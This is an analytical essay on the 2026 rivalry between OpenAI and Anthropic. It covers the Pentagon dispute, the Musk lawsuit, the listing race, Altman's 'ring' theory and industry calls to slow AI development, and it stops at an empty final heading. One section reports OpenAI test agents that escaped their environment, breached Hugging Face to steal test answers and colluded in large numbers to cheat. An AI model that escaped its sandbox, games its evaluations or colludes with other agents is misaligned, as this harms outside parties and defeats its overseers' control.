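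The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers. OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards on military systems, so it has at least as much technical power to make a task fail as Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to all lawful uses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. If she is right, the ruling makes it riskier for every company, including those that privately agree with Anthropic, to set any limit on military use.

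For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

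According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Still, its revenue run rate passed $19 billion around the start of March and had reached $30 billion by mid-April. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but it could clearly survive refusing the Pentagon. A smaller developer, or one that depended on government contracts, might not have survived.

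### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business went to trial that spring, and OpenAI used the founding emails in its defence. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI accused him of a "legal ambush" for changing the direction of his case.

Musk was suing as a former donor, but he also owned xAI, a competitor. A ruling that weakened OpenAI would have helped xAI whatever he intended, so his account needs support from documents. Altman's does too, because he was defending his company and his reputation.

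The most telling evidence of rivalry was in messages from 2022 in which Altman discussed how to keep new competitors from raising money. The messages do not show that he broke a promise to Musk. Musk's own conduct also looked competitive, since he signed the 2023 pause letter while setting up xAI.

OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, and the verdict did not require the company to change how it tests or releases models. The main benefit for outsiders was access to emails, diaries and sworn testimony that the companies would otherwise have kept private.

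The feud affected the politics of AI safety in one respect. OpenAI suspected that Musk was directing or influencing some of the nonprofits that criticised it. Platformer reported that, as part of OpenAI's inquiry, a sheriff served a subpoena at the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, a California law on transparency for AI developers. OpenAI was entitled to look for evidence against Musk, its opponent in court. But a small charity cannot easily afford lawyers, and the prospect of a subpoena could discourage others from campaigning for rules that OpenAI dislikes.

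Musk was more flexible with Anthropic than with OpenAI. By May, Anthropic needed computing power so badly that it was renting one of his data centres.

### The race to list

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with regulators to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. As late as May, many advisers had expected OpenAI to start the process first, and OpenAI had told some investors that it might list as early as September.

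Each company wanted to go public first because investors had little to compare it with. The first to list would influence how investors valued the second, and its chief executive might come to speak for the industry. The analyst Gil Luria told Reuters that the first company would also set an example of how a frontier developer reports its finances. Executives at both companies pressed their advisers for news of the other's plans. Some banks were working for both companies and put up barriers between their teams to prevent leaks.

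OpenAI and Anthropic already disagreed about how to report revenue. In an April memo to staff, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic was inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud companies that take a share of the price. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue (the gross method) and treats the partner's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only what remains after Microsoft takes its share (the net method).

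Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and running the model costs $50. Under the gross method, the developer reports revenue of $100, costs of $70 and a profit of $30. Under the net method, it reports revenue of $80, costs of $50 and the same profit. But investors often value fast-growing companies at a multiple of revenue. At 20 times revenue, the developer would be valued at $2,000 under the gross method and $1,600 under the net method. However, the gross method makes its profit margin look lower, at 30% instead of 37.5%.

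American accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company is the "principal", roughly the one really selling the service. Anthropic says it is the principal and its cloud partners are only distribution channels. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, said the difference was defensible because the two companies' partnerships have different terms.

Dresser's $8 billion figure is less convincing than her general point. Subtracting it from Anthropic's latest reported run rate of $30 billion would have left $22 billion, below OpenAI's $25 billion. But a source told Semafor that $8 billion was the amount OpenAI would add to its own figure by switching to the gross method. It would equal the share taken by Anthropic's partners only if they took the same amount as Microsoft. Investors could fairly ask for comparable figures, but OpenAI had not shown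 that Anthropic's run rate was overstated by $8 billion.

In the same memo, which Platformer quoted, Dresser accused Anthropic of relying on fear and restriction and of wanting a small elite to control AI. Two people told Reuters that her messages were meant to reassure staff discouraged by Anthropic's growth. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that such caricatures encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. His worry is reasonable, though OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025 despite competing hard for customers and staff.

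The hurry to list also caused friction inside OpenAI. Three people told Reuters that Altman had clashed with Sarah Friar, the finance chief, over whether the company could meet the requirements for a public listing so quickly. He reportedly told her to figure it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Another person said that Friar had since told advisers the leadership agreed on timing. Altman said publicly that he did not want to rush, and OpenAI later postponed its listing. The reported clash is fairly good evidence that rivalry put pressure on OpenAI's financial decisions, but it concerned the company's readiness for shareholders and regulators, not the safety of its models.

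## April 2026: Altman's "Shakespearean drama" and other explanations of the conflict

On 10 April 2026, shortly before Musk's lawsuit came to trial, Altman published a personal blog post giving his explanation of the conflict. He thought the prospect of controlling AGI had made people in the industry behave badly. He wrote the post within hours of an attack on his home. Earlier that week, The New Yorker had published a long article about whether he could be trusted.

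### The attack, the article and the post

At about four that morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, according to the criminal complaint, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. That Sunday, police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near the house, but OpenAI said the gunfire had nothing to do with Altman.

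The New Yorker article drew on conversations with more than 100 people. In his post, Altman called it "incendiary". He said he had brushed aside a warning that it made things more dangerous for him, and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". NonZero Newsletter took him to be suggesting that the article had helped cause the attack. The evidence for such a link is thin. The suspect had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, about two years before the attack, and prosecutors described a document about extinction, not about Altman's honesty. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that Altman later called "incendiary" a "bad word choice" after a "tough day".

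Altman wrote that there was "so much Shakespearean drama" between the companies because "once you see AGI you can't unsee it." He compared the effect to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over others and corrupts most of those who touch it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that this dynamic "makes people do crazy things". He said the ring stood for "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not for AGI itself.

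On this account, people can fight over AGI without being greedy. Someone who expects AGI to give its owner enormous power will care a great deal about who owns it. If he distrusts the other candidates, controlling it himself can look like the responsible choice, and they may think the same about him. OpenAI's founders had much the same argument about Hassabis and Musk in 2017.

Altman also gave a milder explanation. He said OpenAI's founders had known that the stakes would greatly amplify "personal disagreements between well-meaning people". He admitted to being "conflict-averse" and to handling his dispute with the old board badly, but said he was proud of having refused Musk "unilateral control" of OpenAI (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*). In this account, Musk was the one seeking power, but Altman's 2022 messages about making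 it harder for new competitors to raise money suggest that he also wanted to stay ahead.

### What sharing would mean

Altman's remedy was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He wanted to do this by giving individuals more power and keeping the democratic process "more powerful than companies". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power.

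He had long held this view. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* reports that in 2016 he wanted people across much of the world to elect representatives to a board that would govern AI. He raised the danger again in October 2026, when he told employees about three possible endgames for superintelligence. In one, a single company becomes strong enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). His worry therefore seems to be more than a reaction to a frightening night, but ten years after he proposed the elected board, no such body governs OpenAI.

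The remedy is also vague about what people would share. Anyone can use ChatGPT, but users have no say in what OpenAI trains next or when it releases new models. OpenAI could give up more control by publishing its best models' weights, which would let others run and modify them. But in July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both companies have good safety reasons for this, but they also make their money from models that customers cannot download.

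OpenAI published new principles later in April. TechRadar noted that they mentioned AGI only in passing and focused on getting AI to more people, which fits Altman's post. But the principles left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, which was the closest OpenAI had come to a written plan for letting another developer get there first.

In August OpenAI started a small team to study how a free society can preserve "individual rights and agency" as AI advances. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opened the team's blog with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain power. The same question applies to Altman's post, because it proposed no way for outsiders to overrule OpenAI.

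### The call for calmer language

Altman ended by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI after the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Platformer replied that the heads of the AI companies had inflamed the debate themselves. In 2014 Musk said that "we are summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter argued that if they meant these warnings, they should have expected the public to be alarmed.

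Altman appealed for calm, but he wrote in the same post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* distinguishes between saying that a technology could kill everyone, which is a claim about cause and effect, and calling the people who build it murderers, which mostly inflames. He thought people should keep making the first kind of statement if they believed it, and stop making the second. By that test, both Altman's earlier warnings and his appeal for calm were acceptable.

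The appeal for everyone to tone down their rhetoric had little visible effect inside OpenAI. The issue of Platformer that discussed it also covered Dresser's memo attacking Anthropic.

Platformer's more serious criticism was that Altman praised democratic control while OpenAI fought attempts to exercise it. The company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor then vetoed. It also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In Illinois, it backed a bill that would protect developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally". The columnist has a personal tie to Anthropic, but OpenAI's positions on this legislation are on the public record.

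Lobbying is part of the democratic process, and a company can support regulation while opposing a particular bill. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government, not individual states, should set the rules for frontier AI. That is a reasonable defense of its opposition to SB 1047, but a poor defense of its support for an Illinois bill that would have reduced its own responsibility.

### Money, traps, grudges and principles

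The simplest alternative to Altman's theory is that OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting over customers. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) described the founders' principles as giving way to "an arms race for market share". Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which would alarm any market leader. Commercial competition also explains the timing of the feud well, since the Super Bowl commercials, the accounting dispute and the rush to go public all came as Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI or overtaking it.

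A columnist at Semafor pointed out that Claude had succeeded mainly with businesses and ChatGPT with the general public, and called each company's pursuit of the other's market a distraction. If that is right, rivalry may have led both to spend money unwisely. But successful companies often try to enter neighbouring markets, so the columnist's point is only a weak objection to the commercial explanation.

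Another possible explanation is a collective action problem, which would account for the companies' haste without assuming that anyone is greedy or dishonest. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives and researchers increasingly describing a race that they could not safely slow on their own, an explanation that also suits their employers.

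The trap explains why companies move fast much better than it explains why they insult each other. Companies that want to slow down together need to trust one another, so calling a rival dishonest works against their own interest. They should also welcome laws that bind everybody. The trap therefore does not easily explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have covered its main American competitors too.

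Personal history explains the insults better than commercial competition does. Several of the people involved had fallen out at OpenAI years before their companies competed for customers. According to SmarterX's summary of reporting on those years, Daniela Amodei offered to step down from the language-model project rather than let Brockman join it. In early 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister, according to Fortune (2026). Google has competed with OpenAI just as hard, but their leaders have not had a public feud on this scale. In the Financial Times commentary *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) went further and blamed the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models.

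But people without these grudges have behaved similarly. Dresser joined OpenAI long after Amodei had left. Google's managers relaxed their safety reviews after ChatGPT's release because they feared for their business. Competitiveness may also extend beyond a few individuals. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thought cutthroat competition seemed "hard-coded into tech executives". If the industry tends to promote very competitive people, anyone who replaces one of them will usually be very competitive too.

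Finally, the companies may sincerely disagree about what is safe. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict downloadable models, which Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei said, however, that the company had never called for a ban, and he described less capable open models as "a public good". Anthropic also wanted tighter export controls on AI chips.

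All three companies sell access to closed models, so they had a similar commercial reason not to sign the letter. Anthropic's refusal is therefore some evidence of a real difference in views, but it is not conclusive, because Google and OpenAI also publish open models and Anthropic does not. The leaders' agreement in 2023 that AI might cause extinction suggests that they differ less about the size of the danger than about who should handle it and how.

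### Comparing the explanations with the record

Most of these explanations fit the fact that the companies quarrel. They differ more clearly about what would make the quarrels stop.

| Main cause | New leaders take over | Nobody can get rich from AI | A rule that outsiders can check binds every company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wish to control AGI | Conflict returns if they expect AGI soon | Conflict continues | Conflict moves to who controls the rule |
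| Commercial incentives | Conflict continues | Conflict mostly ends | Companies compete in other ways and look for loopholes |
| Collective action problem | Racing continues | Racing eases, unless they still fear a rival's AGI | Racing slows |
| Personal grievance | Feud mostly ends | Feud continues | Feud continues |
| Disagreement about safety | Conflict continues if they hold the same views | Conflict continues | Conflict ends only if they agree with the rule |

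OpenAI's early years are the closest thing to a test of whether the conflict would occur without money at stake. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell, and its founders still fought bitterly over who would control AGI. Commercial competition cannot explain much of that dispute. The test is imperfect because the founders were already discussing a for-profit company, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of wealth had influenced them. Still, Altman's theory and personal distrust both explain the dispute better than commercial competition does.

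OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, and within two days they were talking to Anthropic about a merger, which is hard to imagine while he was in charge. This suggests that personal relations were a real obstacle to cooperation. But staff and investors then forced the directors to take him back, partly because so much money was at stake. Altman was also gone for only five days, which was too short a time to show whether OpenAI would have released models more slowly under somebody else.

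Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, risking a contract and much of its government business. That fits a sincere disagreement about safety better than a purely commercial explanation. Anthropic could not have known beforehand that its other sales would grow fast enough to make up for the loss, which weakens the cynical view that it refused for the publicity.

Musk's decision to rent a data centre to Anthropic fits both explanations, money and personal feeling, because Anthropic was a paying customer and also the main competitor of the company Musk was suing.

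OpenAI's postponed listing is similarly ambiguous. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported in September that the company was holding off for the year while it continued its safety efforts. A company driven only by investors would probably not delay willingly. But OpenAI's finance chief had reportedly doubted months earlier that it would be ready to list so soon, so safety may not have been the only reason.

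Altman's theory is harder to test than the others because almost any fight between people who expect AGI can be read as a fight over the ring. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives an example that seems to support it. Anthropic introduced a policy under which it could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems, then withdrew it after criticism. Konwinski argued that a company controlling access to the frontier can start to see itself as the "governor" of the technology. But a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop competitors from copying its model.

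On this evidence, commercial pressure and the collective action problem best explain why the companies hurry, and old grievances best explain the hostility between OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman's theory helps explain the behavior of the founders, who repeatedly responded to distrust of a powerful developer by trying to build AGI themselves. It explains much less about ordinary decisions such as when to launch a chatbot. By April 2026, the collective action explanation had not been put to its most direct test, because no rule with outside checks limited how fast all the frontier developers could go.

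## July to September 2026: rival chief executives call for a slower pace

That summer, the companies began to ask for something like that rule. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of some of its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step supervision. A week later, more than a thousand employees of competing developers asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

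### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. The models broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, identified the models as the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research system. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and had already gone to the police when OpenAI realised, days later, that its test was responsible.

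Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate damage was limited, but many people called the incident a "warning shot". An outside investigation by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, made it look worse. Summarizing the investigation's August findings in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had worked together on a message board to cheat, and that around 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, including in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board.

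None of this shows that a competitor made OpenAI hurry. A company without rivals could also have built an insecure test environment and overlooked a warning. But the breach gave people at every company a concrete example of what they feared.

Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also deactivated the research system and restricted access to it. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI has promised in its safety framework to halt development. OpenAI has not confirmed this, so it is unclear whether its rules required the pause. Training had resumed by late September, when OpenAI paused it again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second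 time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that agents had got out of another secure environment despite the improvements made since July.

OpenAI made the first pause without any agreement that its rivals would pause too. A developer can evidently stop on its own for long enough to repair a fault. That is much easier than slowing down for a year while competitors catch up, and OpenAI also had its own reasons to prevent a second breach.

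### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a few paragraphs published on 28 July, warns that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. It says society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing progress across the whole frontier.

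They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone did, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Leicht and Singer (2026) cautioned in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the science of verifying a slowdown is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

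An early version of the statement's page listed 1,171 names. The count passed 1,200 the day after publication and was nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Jan Leike and John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed. They were employees, and their signatures did not bind their companies. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

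Schulman said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In a stag hunt, where each firm prefers to be careful if the other is, that knowledge could be enough to change what both do. Leo Gao of OpenAI described something closer to a prisoner's dilemma when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, knowing that rivals are worried does not help much, and the companies need an enforceable agreement. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

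The idea for the statement probably did not come from the breach, though the breach was recent when people signed. The statement is about automated research and does not mention escaping agents. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.

The companies also had a commercial reason to want agreed rules. In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had restricted several models with little explanation. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Because officials could restrict their models at any time, the companies may have preferred a slowdown with known terms that also applied to their rivals.

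### A resignation at Anthropic

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) dates his posts to four days before Amodei's essay. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of this risk above 10% within ten years.

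Coxon was describing what his colleagues thought could happen by 2030, whereas Hubinger gave a probability for a period that runs until 2036. Neither said extinction was the likely outcome, though 10% would be an extraordinary risk for any company to acknowledge.

Trent regards such warnings as marketing for Anthropic and calls existential risk the company's real marketing department. That view is hard to reconcile with a researcher who quit and whose warning became public while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Hubinger's agreement was also awkward for the company because he still worked there.

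The warnings soon became a political issue. Members of Congress were urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. The midterm elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Political pressure explains the timing of September's announcements better than the breach does, since the breach had already been public for seven weeks.

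### Saturday, 12 September

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later, Musk quoted it on X, his social network, and wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz found this surprising because Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 pause letter.

Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips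 to most of the industry, dissented two days earlier.

The replies differed greatly in what they committed each executive to do. Altman made a promise that outsiders could later check, while Hassabis expressed approval of the direction. Musk replied with three words that did not commit SpaceX to anything and that, according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*, "cost Elon Musk nothing". Every developer gains when its rivals slow down, so agreement in principle is weak evidence of what each would do.

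Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He gave the interview on the Friday, before the essay appeared, so he was not simply answering Amodei. Postponing a listing is expensive, so the decision is a stronger signal than a post on X, though safety may not have been the only reason for it.

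### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that in six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not see the breach as OpenAI's failure alone. Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents, and he thought every developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

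He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm that they had. The idea had made little sense to him in 2023, because models then were too weak to act, deceive or attack in the ways that worried people. Studying them for such dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 models could do these things, so researchers would have something to study in the extra time. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

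The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company lets an outside team, such as METR, work inside it with the access of ordinary employees. Huamani and Chan report that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others.
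2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have all sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

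Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

The other steps depend on the first, because companies can hardly keep an agreement to slow down if none can tell whether the rest are obeying it. The second step is much less definite. Leicht pointed out that the industry had not agreed on how to measure a slower pace. The measure could be a model's abilities, the computing power spent on training, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice would affect companies differently. For instance, a cap on training computation would hurt a company with plenty of chips more than one with better methods.

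### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wrote that in the second step, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects that have not slowed down "will pull ahead".

Suppose, for example, that American developers are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese developers continue at the old American speed. China catches up after twelve months. In that time the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months for safety work. If they cut their speed by only a quarter, the lead lasts 24 months. They make 18 months' worth of progress in that time and again gain six. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months if the leader moves at a fraction *s* of full speed. The time gained is always *L*, so a gentler slowdown spreads the same gain over a longer period.

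Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so coordination among democracies would be enough only if America's lead over China were that long. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed.

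The example does not account for how much Chinese developers may learn from American models. If they learn a good deal, a slower American frontier would slow them down too, and the lead would last longer than calculated.

### The dare

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", replied late that Saturday night. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier AI development voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a ploy for the election season. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the rules that govern it written or enforced in its own favour.

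The dare was reasonable for much of the plan, because any company can admit evaluators, test for longer or pause to repair its security on its own. Altman told reporters that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Anthropic also took its first step alone, and both companies began to admit evaluators that autumn.

A refusal to go first would not show that the companies were insincere about the second step, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma can want everyone to slow down and still lose by going first. Sacks's position also had a gap. He spent that Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown would let China catch up, which would apply equally to a voluntary slowdown. Two days later, he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers'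 responsibility.

Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the companies instead of a system of government approval. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) observed that Europe had already made that choice, with strict rules due to start on 9 December. Liability lets each company decide how to be careful and makes it pay when it is not. It works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and the kind of catastrophe Hubinger had in mind might leave nobody to sue. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei accepted liability in his follow-up essay in November but wanted regulation as well.

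### Who gains from slowing down?

Like Sacks, Karpf suspected the companies' motives, although he has long criticised the industry from a different direction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race. A limit on everyone's progress tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. The pause letter of 2023 would have had the opposite effect, because it would have held back only OpenAI while its rivals caught up.

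Karpf's more practical objection was to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can report what it sees, which may embarrass a company, but it has no power to punish one. This is a good argument for Amodei's request that governments make the evaluators compulsory, and for not expecting too much of them until then.

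Karpf also observed that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's listing. Anthropic looks worse than OpenAI in this respect, and a company with public shareholders may find it harder to accept slower growth. Anthropic could answer that its share structure protects it from shareholder pressure, and that it needs the money whatever pace it chooses.

The plan could still be a trick to protect Anthropic even though three of its competitors supported it, because established companies can all benefit from a rule that keeps newcomers out. A stronger argument against that suspicion is that start-ups can hardly reach the frontier anyway when the leaders are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. Among competitors, a badly designed rule could hurt the makers of cheap, downloadable models most, including Chinese ones. How much the plan would entrench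 the leaders therefore depends on details that the essay left open, such as how large a developer must be before the limits apply to it.

### "Sick conspiracy"

Trump opposed a slower pace because of China. According to Grech, he said on a visit to Ireland that it would be a gift to a competitor, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the alarm. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

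China's foreign ministry gave the argument some support when it dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", because American companies could not assume that Chinese ones would slow down with them. Singer thought the response reflected China's suspicion that America wanted to contain its economy, and that China might change its position once its companies saw more dangerous behaviour in their own models. Amodei's essay had not made China easier to persuade, since it named the Chinese Communist Party as the chief authoritarian threat. Shultz accused him of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

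One reply to the China argument was that America's real advantage was its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, and not its few months' lead in research. Parrack (2026) argued this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more of these systems and more experiments at once, so it could slow down and later speed up again faster than its rival. Parrack also considered how this could fail, for example if China pooled its chips and America could not, or if export controls on chips broke down.

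Parrack's case is weakest in assuming that computing power will matter more in future than it has until now. Nine times the computing power had so far produced a lead of only months. The assumption is plausible if AI systems take over research, but pacing is meant to restrain that process.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America could not simply stop while China continued, but doubted that a small Chinese lead would be decisive, because military and economic strength also depend on factories, energy, minerals and alliances. He asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. The question applies even more to Trump's position than to Amodei's. Building such AI first is an advantage only if the winner can control it, and OpenAI had just failed to control a test.

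Amodei accepted more of the China argument than his opponents admitted. His second step was limited by the American lead, so in principle it would end before China overtook the United States. The remaining disagreement was partly about how to measure that lead. It can't be measured directly, and a government that overestimated it by a few months could lose it without noticing.

### Agreements between competitors

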